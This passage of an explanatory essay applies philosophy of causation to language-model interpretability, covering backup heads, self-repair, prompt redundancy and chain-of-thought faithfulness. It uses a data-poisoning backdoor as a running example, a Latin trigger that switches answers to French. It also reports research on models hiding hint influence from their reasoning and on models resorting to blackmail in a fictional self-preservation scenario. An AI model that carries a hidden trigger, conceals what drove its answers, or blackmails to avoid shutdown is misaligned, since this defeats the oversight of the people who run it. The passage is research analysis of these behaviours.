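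If one of these networks mislabels a photograph that its twin gets right, the altered weight was a cause of the mistake. The weight doesn't explain what the networks have in common, such as their ability to recognise most photographs, which comes from the training data. Planted documents can explain a shared behaviour, since 250 of them installed the trigger in Souly and colleagues' models from different random starting points.

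### Whether the rounding error was a cause

The model answered the bilingual prompt in French when run in BF16 and in English when run in FP16. The experimenter changed the format and kept the prompt and decoding method the same. By the counterfactual test, the rounding was a cause of the French answer.

Every run involves rounding, so a claim that rounding caused the answer needs a stated alternative, just as "without the Latin phrase" did. "The answer is in French because of the rounding in BF16 rather than FP16" includes one, and anyone with the model can check it. The comparison doesn't single out any one rounding, because changing the format changes billions of them, including those of the stored weights.

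The relation is poor in other respects, however, because it is neither stable nor specific. Rewording the question so that English leads by 1 instead of 0.01 would make the format irrelevant, at least to the first word. Rounding also doesn't generally push the output towards French, and on another bilingual prompt the same change of format could turn French into English or do nothing. Rounding only determines the choice between two candidates that the prompt and the weights have already made almost equal.

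The rounding error therefore explains why this run came out in French and the other in English. Someone puzzled by the answer usually needs to know why the two languages were within 0.01 of each other, which the rounding error doesn't explain. They were that close because half of the question was in French and training taught the model to follow the user's language. A developer who switched to a 32-bit format would get the same language every time for this exact prompt, but slightly different wording could still change the language. An instruction to answer in English would put English clearly ahead of French.

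General claims about rounding can be more stable than claims about a single run. For example, the claim that low precision makes answers differ between machines holds for many models and prompts, and engineers can use it to decide what to change. The claim is about how much answers vary, so it can't be used to predict any particular answer.

The trigger differs from the rounding error on each of these points. In Gaperon-8B, it raised the median difference between French and English logits by 6.2. Du and colleagues put the typical rounding disturbance in a logit at about 0.026, more than 200 times smaller, though the models and measures differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide. A shift of 6.2 overcomes most leads, which is why the phrase works on nearly all English prompts. The trigger also always pushes towards French, so someone who knows about it can predict the language of the answer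 to a new question, whereas knowing that rounding changed one answer does not help them predict the next.

A developer can't distinguish these cases from a single pair of runs. Three ordinary Latin words that the model was never specially trained to respond to might also make it answer the bilingual prompt in French, and in that run they would be as much a cause as the real trigger. To find out which kind of cause the words are, the developer can measure the other language's lead over French before adding them, or add the same words to twenty other prompts.

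## What if something else would have produced the same behaviour?

Suppose a user pastes the Latin phrase into a question that is already in French, and a Gaperon model answers in French. The model would still answer in French if the user only deleted the phrase or only translated the question into English. By simple counterfactual dependence, neither the phrase nor the language of the question caused the French answer, even though making both changes would produce an answer in English.

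### Two rocks and one bottle

Philosophers study this problem with a story in which two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. In one version, both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, and either would have shattered it alone. This is overdetermination, where two or more causes are each sufficient, so removing one doesn't change the effect. In the other version, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle first, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. This is preemption, where one cause produces the effect and so prevents a backup from producing it. In both versions, the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, so her throw is not a cause under simple dependence. That seems plainly wrong in the second version, since her rock is the one that broke the bottle.

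Two artificial neurons can show both overdetermination and preemption. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ feed a third neuron, $B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$, which can't rise above 1. In overdetermination, the input sets both $A_1$ and $A_2$ to 1. In preemption, the input sets $A_1$ to 1, and $A_1$ suppresses $A_2$ through $A_2 = 1 - A_1$.

| Intervention | Overdetermination | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| None | $A_1 = 1$, $A_2 = 1$, $B = 1$ | $A_1 = 1$, $A_2 = 0$, $B = 1$ |
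| Set $A_1$ to 0 | $B = 1$ | $A_2$ rises to 1, so $B = 1$ |
| Set both to 0 | $B = 0$ | $B = 0$ |
| Set $A_1$ to 0 and hold $A_2$ at its original value | $B = 1$ | $B = 0$ |

$B$ behaves the same way under overdetermination and preemption until the experimenter removes $A_1$ while holding $A_2$ at its original value. That test requires access to the activations, so someone who can only edit prompts may be unable to tell which of the two is happening.

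### Verdicts on the two neurons

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's original definition of an actual cause, from 2001, lets the experimenter change other variables before testing for dependence. With $A_2$ set to 0, $B$ depends on $A_1$, so $A_1$ is a cause of $B$'s activity, and by the same argument so is $A_2$. A further condition rules out Billy's throw as a cause when Suzy's rock arrives first. The candidate must still produce the effect if the experimenter resets variables along its path to their actual values, and Billy's throw fails this test because his rock never actually hit the bottle.

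Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allowed the experimenter to hold other variables at their actual values but not to change them. The modified definition has three conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the effect both happened.
2. Some change to the candidate would make the effect disappear, if necessary while other chosen variables stay at the values they actually had.
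3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

In the overdetermined case, changing $A_1$ alone fails the second condition, because $A_2$ is actually 1 and keeps $B$ active. Changing both neurons satisfies the condition, so the pair is the cause and each neuron is only part of a cause. In the preempted case, $A_1$ is a cause by itself, because $B$ falls to 0 when $A_1$ is changed and $A_2$ is held at its actual value of 0.

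Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the effect depends on the candidate cause. When either of two active neurons is enough to produce the effect, $k$ is 1 for each, so each has responsibility 1/2. Their Shapley values are also 1/2, because the neuron added first contributes the whole effect and each comes first in half of the orderings. The two measures differ when the effect needs both neurons, because each neuron then has responsibility 1 but still has a Shapley value of 1/2.

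| Test | Either neuron is enough | Both neurons are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dependence | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Original Halpern-Pearl definition | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Modified definition | Each is part of a joint cause | Each is a cause |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

The original definition and the Shapley values give the same result for both arrangements, so you can't tell from either whether removing one neuron would have changed the behaviour.

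The two scores of 1/2 agree only because there are two neurons. In the one-weight model of training, restoring English required removing at least 100 of the 250 planted documents. By the modified definition, any 100 of the documents form a joint cause. Each document has a degree of responsibility of 1/100, since 99 others must be removed before removing it restores English. But its Shapley value is 1/250, since all the documents share the effect equally.

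Halpern doubts that anyone can prove a definition of causation right and aims only to show that one is useful. For someone who wants to stop a behaviour, the joint cause is the most useful of these answers because, when nothing has to be held fixed, it is a smallest set of things to change.

### Heads that take over

The first clear sign of backups in a language model came from GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers tested these heads by ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average or to a value from another input. They used each head's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names.

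Ablating all the name movers at once reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%, because other heads had begun to do the copying. Wang and colleagues called the eight with the most direct influence backup name movers. They suspected that these backups arose from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

The same thing happens without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion weights that was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they ablated whole layers by replacing their activations with activations from other prompts. When they ablated an important attention layer, a later one often contributed more.

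They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The total effect is the change in the output when the rest of the network responds to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when everything else is held at its original value, the same intervention that separated preemption from overdetermination above. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, changes in later layers made up for about 70% of what the ablation removed. Only some of this came from later layers taking over the ablated layer's role. Some came from the late MLPs, which normally push down the most likely token and pushed it down less after an ablation.

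Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the gap between a head's direct effect on the logit and the actual change in the logit when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was larger than the direct effect that had been removed.

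Some self-repair comes from the model rescaling its final activation to a standard size before computing the logits, rather than from any head or neuron. Ablating a head usually makes this activation smaller, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. On average this restored around 30% of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a rough indication. A network can therefore appear to have a backup when the rescaling has made up part of the loss.

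### Backup or counterweight

Two small circuits from McGrath and colleagues show why compensation is hard to interpret. In both, the output is $y = x + f$, where $x$ is a component with normal value $u$ and $f$ is a later component that depends on $x$. In the first circuit, $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ if someone sets $x$ to 0. In the second, $f$ always equals $-x$. Removing $x$ doesn't change the output in either circuit, and $x$ has the same direct effect in both. But the first circuit normally outputs $u$ because of $x$, with $f$ as a backup, while the second always outputs 0 because $f$ cancels $x$.

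Cancellation is usually partial in real models. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Nothing has replaced the head's contribution, even though it looks as though the network has repaired 70% of the damage.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is the general explanation of self-repair. They had four models judge statements true or false, and identified one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value through neutral to the value for the opposite verdict, and measured what later components contributed at each step. A backup's contribution should stay constant until the signal is weak enough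 to switch it on, then jump, whereas a counterweight opposes the signal all along, so its contribution should change in proportion to the signal.

Of 81 later components, 68 changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those moved against the signal. In GPT-2 small, Ahmad and colleagues could test ten heads from the name task. Seven changed linearly, all against the signal.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch but weaker evidence against backups. A backup that contributes nothing in a normal run, and steadily more as the signal weakens, would produce a line with the same slope. To tell a backup from a counterweight, we need to know what the component contributes in a normal run. The four featured examples, one per model, oppose the correct verdict in normal runs, so they are counterweights. The experiment also covers only one task in the four larger models, and the researchers chose components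 whose output favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsity.

Other results suggest that other components also take over from ablated ones. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates repair due to weakened opposition from repair due to increased support. It reports that ablating ten heads that retrieve information in GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair, of which 0.51 came from remaining components that now supported the answer more. When twenty or more heads were ablated, increased support contributed at least twice as much repair as weakened opposition.

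Some behaviours have no backup that researchers can find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search in four models for a second circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things. With the original circuit removed, the same search method found almost nothing that could replace it, though the method could have missed a backup spread thinly across the network.

### Causes that single ablations miss

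Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, turned these problems into a general criticism of interpretability research. In most causal methods, researchers change one component and check whether the output changes. If either of two neurons is enough to bring a third close to its maximum, removing only one has little effect, and a researcher may discard both as causes. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political terms, and both help the model to name a country. They might be interchangeable on a narrow set of questions, but questions that contain only one kind of term would show the effect of each neuron. Mueller therefore recommends varied data.

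Mueller treats backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that ablation would find the active component but not its backup. But ablation finds the active component only if the backup compensates partially. If the backup compensates fully, removing the active component changes nothing, as in the table of interventions. Even the 5% drop in GPT-2 small could fall below a researcher's threshold for importance. Wang and colleagues originally found the name movers by measuring their direct effects on the output.

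Mueller argues that missing even a few components could matter, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions could then follow a pattern and distort the picture. Effects in networks also come in degrees, so partial causes should still show up when components are removed one at a time, but researchers may discard them anyway. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 0.7 in the two-neuron example, removing either lowers $B$ from 1 to 0.7, an effect of 0.3, and removing both lowers it to 0. Researchers often keep only the components whose effects are above some cut-off, and a cut-off of 0.5 would discard both neurons, although together they account for all of $B$.

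Mueller also concedes that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components that promote the same output usually add to one another, so each has its own measurable effect. The warning about overdetermined components was therefore about a possibility. Pruning experiments made it plausible, since networks often keep working after engineers delete many of their weights.

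Later work has come closer to an example. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports OR gates among the connections behind the name task, mostly between components in nearby layers. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studied a language model with explicit logic units. Ablating one unit barely changed the next-token predictions, while ablating a whole block did more damage than the single ablations added together. Redundant causes should produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that any one unit is sufficient.

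The French heads in the larger Gaperon models are another possible case of overdetermination because they behaved like part of an OR gate, but Lasnier and colleagues inferred the other routes to French without identifying them. A convincing demonstration would show, for one set of components in a large model, that each restores the behaviour alone, that removing any one has little effect, and that removing them all eliminates the behaviour. The evidence so far makes overdetermination inside language models likely but doesn't show how common it is.

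### The boulder and the hiker

Mueller's second criticism is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive, meaning that each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if it had never moved.

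In self-repair, as in the boulder case, one event threatens an outcome and also sets off the response that protects it. The ablation corresponds to the boulder, and the backup heads' copying corresponds to the ducking. Ablating the name movers makes the backup heads copy "Mary", and their copying makes the model output "Mary". But the ablation didn't make the model output "Mary", since the model would have done so without it.

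A circuit diagram can mislead. Even if it shows an arrow from one component to a second, and another from the second to the output, changing the first component might not change the output. Mueller takes from Halpern two conditions that together guarantee that the output would change: the first component can bring about every possible value of the second, and every path from the first to the output runs through the second. These conditions rarely hold when the second component is a single neuron or attention head, because a network has so many routes around it.

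If researchers diagram a network using only the components that affect its final output, they lose the steps that explain how those components work. Earlier researchers had found a feature (a pattern of activation with an apparent meaning) that helps the small model Pythia-70M continue numbered lists, but their diagram showed nothing leading to it. Mueller measured effects on this feature instead of on the output, and found that features for particular numbers fed features for lists of numbers, which fed features for increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping only the local links that explain the most, because keeping them all would make the diagram unreadable.

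### Redundant cues in a prompt

Overdetermination is much easier to create in a prompt than to find inside a network. Suppose an English question about roses also contains the greeting "Bonjour", a remark that the reader knows only French, and a request to answer in French, and that any one of these would be enough to make the model answer in French. A common way to find the important words is to delete them one at a time and see what changes. Here the answer stays in French whichever cue is deleted, so this method finds no cause. Adding each cue alone to the plain question would show that each is enough.

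If the model needs all three words of a Latin trigger, deleting any one of them from an otherwise English prompt makes it return to English, so the deletion test marks every word as important. The test finds causes like these, which are easy to disrupt, but misses a cause when the rest of the prompt is enough to produce the same behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly argues that a component may play a role even if intervening on it leaves the behaviour unchanged.

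Redundancy can also be partial. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) measured how adding words to phrases such as "this movie is" changed a language model's reading of the sentiment. "Horribly bad" was strongly redundant, because both words signal dislike. "Not bad" had a combined effect that neither word has alone, and in "really bad" nearly all the effect came from "bad". Deleting one word at a time would miss most of a redundant effect. Suppose "horribly" and "bad" each lower a sentiment score by 0.8 alone, and together they lower it by 0.9. Deleting either word from the pair then changes the score by only 0.1.

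### Searching for combinations

The obvious remedy is to remove several components at once, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 groups of three and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ groups of any size.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit of only 26 heads was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model and comparing the results. If the circuit lacked a backup head that the model had, the model would keep working when the circuit failed. Testing all 67 million or so subsets was impractical, so they tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and the circuit passed. But when they built subsets greedily, adding one head at a time to make the discrepancy as large as possible, it reached up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the model's normal preference for the right name. These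 subsets mixed heads from several classes, so they would have been hard to guess from the heads' apparent functions.

Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It works when removing each component has at least a small effect on the behaviour. With perfect overdetermination, removing any single component first has no effect, so the search cannot rank the components.

Backups are easier to find if researchers already know the active components, because they can remove those and see which others become important. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea to GPT-2 small and measures how often a known backup ranks above another head. Guessing would score 0.5. The method scored 0.92 when one of the removed heads was wrong, but only 0.74 when four were.

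Mueller also recommends testing both insertion and removal. Inserting each component's normal activation into a run without the behaviour finds every overdetermined cause, and testing all 144 heads both ways takes only 288 interventions per prompt. Inserting the normal activation doesn't work for a preempted backup, because the backup is normally inactive. The experimenter has to force its activation to a high value, which shows what the backup can do but not what it did in the original run.

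Even insertion and removal together miss some causes. If three components are active and any two are enough, neither removing one nor inserting one alone changes the behaviour. The planted documents in the one-weight model are redundant in this way, since 151 are enough and the training data contains 250. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic* avoids searching for the right combination of components by removing a feature's direction from the activations, which deletes the feature from every unit that carries it. This takes one intervention, but the experimenter has to know the direction first.

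Prompts are easier to test, because people can often guess which words form a cue. A developer who lists five possible reasons for a French answer can test all 32 combinations of them. Testing every combination of twenty words would take 1,048,576 prompts, so the developer has to decide which words to treat as a group. Someone who doesn't know about the trigger is unlikely to group three odd Latin words together as a possible reason for the French answer.

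## Which way does causation run?

A cause and its effect are evidence of each other, so a French answer can be evidence of the Latin phrase, just as the phrase is evidence that French will follow. But an intervention usually works only from cause to effect.

Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, discusses the asymmetry between cause and effect through an old puzzle. If a flagpole has height $H$ and the sun stands at angle $A$ above the horizon, the shadow has length $S = H/\tan A$. With the sun at 45 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow. Any one of the three quantities can be calculated from the other two, so the equation alone doesn't identify the effect. Interventions show that the shadow depends on the pole and not the reverse. Cutting the pole to 5 metres shortens the shadow to 5 metres, but blocking the sunlight removes the shadow and leaves the pole's height unchanged.

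Woodward accepts time order as evidence of causal direction, but he objects that defining the cause as whatever comes first doesn't explain why direction should matter to an explanation. Time order can also mislead, since a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

The layers of a network show the same asymmetry as the flagpole. Overwriting the activations at layer 20 of Gaperon-8B changes layers 21 to 31 but not layers 0 to 19, which have already finished computing. Influence also runs only forwards through the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out that the activation at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Adding the Latin phrase to the end of a question about roses therefore leaves the activations at the question's words unchanged, apart from rounding.

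### Recovering the prompt from the activations

A prompt can be worked out from its effects, like the height of the pole. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that standard transformer language models are injective with probability 1, meaning that no two prompts produce exactly the same final activation at the last position. The prompt and the activation therefore determine each other.

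In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two different prompts' activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They construct one setting of the weights where the distance isn't zero, ruling out the first case. Random starting weights therefore have zero probability of giving the two prompts the same activations. This remains true after training, because the training steps can't map a region with volume into a set with none.

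The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round, so Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs. They found none in any model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two final activations were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

They then recovered prompts from activations. Their algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first activation, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes at most about a million trials, although there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts. The algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 small exactly, in 28 seconds on average. But it needs the activations at every position. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method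 to future work.

The activations do not cause the prompt, even though an algorithm can recover the prompt from them. Suppose a user asks about roses, and an experimenter overwrites all the activations at layer 20 with those from a question about tulips. Applied to layer 20, the recovery algorithm would return the question about tulips, although the user asked about roses. The rule that leads from prompts to activations keeps working whatever prompt the experimenter types, but the reverse rule fails when someone sets the activations directly. Woodward ties causal direction to this kind of stability under intervention.

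Inside the recovery program, the activations are the input, and changing them does change the text that the program prints. Woodward describes a similar reversal with a gas. In a rigid container, volume and temperature determine the pressure, but under a weighted piston, temperature and pressure determine the volume. The same gas law holds in both cases, so the equation alone can't determine the direction of causation. The direction also depends on which quantities the set-up fixes and which it leaves free to respond.

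Finding information in an activation also doesn't show that the information affects the answer. Because the mapping from prompts to final activations is injective, the final activation identifies the whole prompt, including stray spaces that may make no difference to the answer.

### What recordings can't reveal

Someone who could only record activations, not overwrite them, would struggle to work out their causal order. Statistical methods look for quantities that stop being related once another is known. Take a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which chance affects every step. If we already know $Y$, learning $X$ doesn't help us predict $Z$, but learning $Y$ does help if we only know $X$. From this difference we can tell that $Y$ is the one next to $Z$.

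*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) examines the case where $Y$ is an exact function of $X$, so $Y$ adds no information about $Z$ once $X$ is known. If $X$ also adds none once $Y$ is known, a common method called the PC algorithm concludes that neither is connected to $Z$ and deletes both links. In a network, $X$ could be all the activations in layer 5, $Y$ all those in layer 6, and $Z$ a randomly sampled token. The method would then find no cause for the token.

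Such methods assume that the data are "faithful" to the causal graph, meaning that the data contain only the independences that the arrows imply. According to *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, 2024), when variables are related deterministically, generally no graph satisfies both this assumption and the usual rule linking arrows to probabilities. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* applies the point to neural networks, where each layer is a deterministic function of the one below. This is a problem only when inferring the arrows from recordings, since the program code still specifies them.

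Even when the relation between two variables involves no randomness, observation sometimes gives a clue about which is the cause. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the function that turns it into the effect. Suppose $X$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $Y = X^2$. The density of $Y$ is then $1/(2\sqrt{y})$, which is also the slope of the reverse function $\sqrt{y}$. That match would be a strange coincidence if $Y$ were the cause, so $X$ is the better candidate. The assumption is doubtful for a trained network, because training adjusts each layer's weights to the activations from the layer below.

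### Loops through the output and through training

When a model writes more than one token, its late layers seem to affect its early ones, because each token they help to choose joins the input. For example, French text in the input appears to make the model write more French, which then becomes part of the input too.

Numbering the steps removes the circle. Let $a_t$ be the activations that the model computes in order to produce token $y_t$. Then

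$$a_1 \to y_1 \to a_2 \to y_2 \to \dots$$

Layer 20 at step 1 affects layer 5 at step 2, but not layer 5 at step 1. The first French word makes the second more likely, and no word helps to cause itself. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* lists cycles among the things that standard causal graphs handle badly, but the software generates text one step at a time, so this loop is easy to unroll.

Training contains a slower loop. The weights produce behaviour, the training procedure scores it, and the score changes the weights. With a step size $\eta$ and a loss $L$, one step of gradient descent is

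$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

If developers reward a model for answering in French, a French answer at step 500 can help cause another at step 501, but it can't cause itself.

In a trained network, an effect can still seem to have produced its own cause. Gaperon's weights, for example, are as they are partly because they produce French after the Latin phrase. Woodward considers a flagpole whose maker wants its shadow to reach a certain spot. The maker's intention, not the shadow, causes the pole's height, and that intention existed before the pole did. For Gaperon, the corresponding causes are the developers' plan and the documents they planted.

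General causal claims may still contain loops. Woodward thinks two types of thing can each cause the other. For example, French text leads to French output, which adds to the French text. This is a true summary of many steps, even though no single step is circular.

### Does the written reasoning cause the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The prompt might cause the reasoning, which then causes the answer, or it might cause both separately, as a drop in air pressure causes both a low barometer reading and a storm.

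Suppose a model with the Latin trigger writes a few lines of reasoning in English and then answers in French. An experimenter can combine the prompt from one run with the reasoning from another and let the model write only the answer.

| How the phrase acts | Phrase present, reasoning from a run without it | Phrase absent, reasoning from a run with it |
|---|---|---|
| Only through the reasoning | English | French |
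| Only directly | French | English |
| By either route alone | French | French |
| Only by both routes together | English | English |

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran early experiments in which they edited models' reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, made similar edits to the reasoning of five models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights on four sets of two-choice questions. For each combination of model and question set, they took 50 correct answers. Replacing the reasoning with "..." changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with faulty reasoning for the opposite answer had more effect, and changed over half of the answers in every model on questions about anachronisms.

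Removing the reasoning had little effect, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that the answer usually doesn't depend on it. The result does show that the reasoning was rarely necessary. But faulty reasoning changed many answers, so the text can influence them, and the direct route from the prompt may only be a backup. Removing the reasoning can't show which route the model used in the original run, just as ablating the name movers in GPT-2 small didn't show that they had been inactive.

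Cox and colleagues also trained probes to predict the final answer from activations just before the reasoning began. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores were above 0.9 on most tasks, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning improved accuracy most. Adding the probe's direction to the activations flipped answers more often than equally large changes at right angles to it. Some models then invented premises to fit the new answer. For example, one wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

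The researchers added this direction at every token after the prompt, including those just before the answer. The flips therefore show that the direction influences the answer, but not that the answer was fixed before the reasoning began. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for a model's decision to call an external tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, and steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test.

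A probe that seems to read the final answer may be reading the next word instead. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) tested probes just before a model named a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. With a different model, task and type of probe, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate, so the pattern isn't general.

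How much the reasoning matters also depends on the task. On Han and colleagues' puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time without reasoning, which is about chance, and 51.1% of the time with it. Producing the reasoning clearly helped, but this comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the content of the words or just from the extra computation.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

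Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can write plausible reasoning that omits the feature that caused the answer, and Chen and colleagues added further evidence in 2025. In a typical experiment, researchers add a short hint to a multiple-choice question and check whether the answer changes and whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

Hints still change recent models' answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models and counted how often each model switched to the hinted option. The average rate ranged from 20.2% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models chose a misleading hint's option over the right one. In 11.8% of them, neither the reasoning nor the visible answer mentioned the hint. In another 55.4%, the reasoning contained words related to the hint, but the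 visible answer did not. These figures come from keyword matching, so they don't show whether the model gave the hint as its reason. In some cases, the model may have chosen the wrong option even without the hint.

A hint may affect the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentions it. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches* with a version of the mixed-run experiment. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each question 100 times with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and 100 times without it. They picked 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted this reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding one more sentence each time, and had the model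 finish the text 100 times from each point.

The more of this reasoning the prompt contained, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The prompt no longer contained the hint, so the hint's influence must have come through the reasoning. The experiment doesn't show how much of the hint's total influence comes this way, because Macar and colleagues chose reasoning that had already reached the hinted answer, and such reasoning would probably favour that answer wherever it came from. Another comparison avoided this selection by using all the reasoning they had collected. In it, the word "Wait", which often comes before a change of mind, appeared 30% less often with the hint than without it. A hint can apparently make a model less likely to reconsider, and no sentence in the reasoning would show this.

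### Editing and resampling the reasoning

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested how reasoning influences a model's answers by inserting thoughts into it, such as that the model should avoid mentioning Lincoln. The insertions reliably changed the answers, but the models rarely mentioned them when asked to explain the change. Qwen3-235B disclosed the most extreme insertions 17.9% of the time. A model's explanation of its answer is therefore weak evidence about what caused it.

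Inserted text may not be typical of what the model would write. Resampling avoids this problem by keeping the reasoning up to a chosen sentence, letting the model write a different sentence and continue, and comparing the final answers. Using this method, *Thought Anchors* (2025) found that sentences that plan or express uncertainty affect the answer more than those that calculate or recall facts.

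The model may also restate a removed idea a few lines later, which hides the idea's effect just as a backup head does. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. They applied this to a fictional scenario in which models resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. Although the models stated this motive, removing statements about self-preservation hardly changed what they did. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, was 0.001 to 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, 0.002 corresponds to a shift of about 3 percentage points. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect.

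Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage the blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or taken from other texts changed the outcome much less than sentences of similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point. Experiments that edit reasoning by hand may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects the outcome.

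### Removing the cause too late

When Macar and colleagues removed the hint, its effect remained. This asymmetry between adding and removing the hint is different from the direction of causation. A switch can turn on a light and a rock can break a bottle, but turning the switch off reverses its effect, while picking up the rock leaves the bottle broken.

"The answer would have been in English without the phrase" can be true even if "the model will return to English if we delete the phrase now" is false. The first statement compares two runs from the beginning, while the second is about the rest of a run that has already started. Suppose a user types the Latin phrase, gets a page of French, deletes only the phrase from the conversation, and asks another question in English. The French page is still in the model's input, and it may be enough to keep the answers in French.

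Early mistakes in a conversation seem to persist in a similar way. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated conversations with 15 models on six kinds of writing and programming task. Performance was 39% lower on average when the details of a request emerged over several messages than when one message specified everything. They conclude that when models take a wrong turn, they "get lost and do not recover". *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the problem as committing early to a wrong reading of an incomplete request.

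The drop in performance doesn't by itself prove that the early mistake causes the later failure, because a gradual conversation differs from a single instruction in other ways. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, not to a lack of ability, and reports a method that significantly reduces it. A more direct test would take two copies of a conversation that has gone wrong, correct the mistake in a new message in one, delete the mistaken reply from the other, and compare the final answers.

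Either remedy might work. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* cites findings that models can often correct an error once someone tells them where it is, and that removing all of a model's earlier replies sometimes does no harm. A user can return a conversation to an earlier state, provided they delete both the mistake and its consequences.

A trigger in the weights is harder to undo. Deleting the 250 planted documents from the data set after training doesn't change the weights. Souly and colleagues' triggers did fade when training continued on ordinary text, but slowly. A developer who wants the model as it would have been without the documents has to retrain from a copy of the weights saved before training reached any of them.

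## Does changing behaviour by intervention show what normally causes it?

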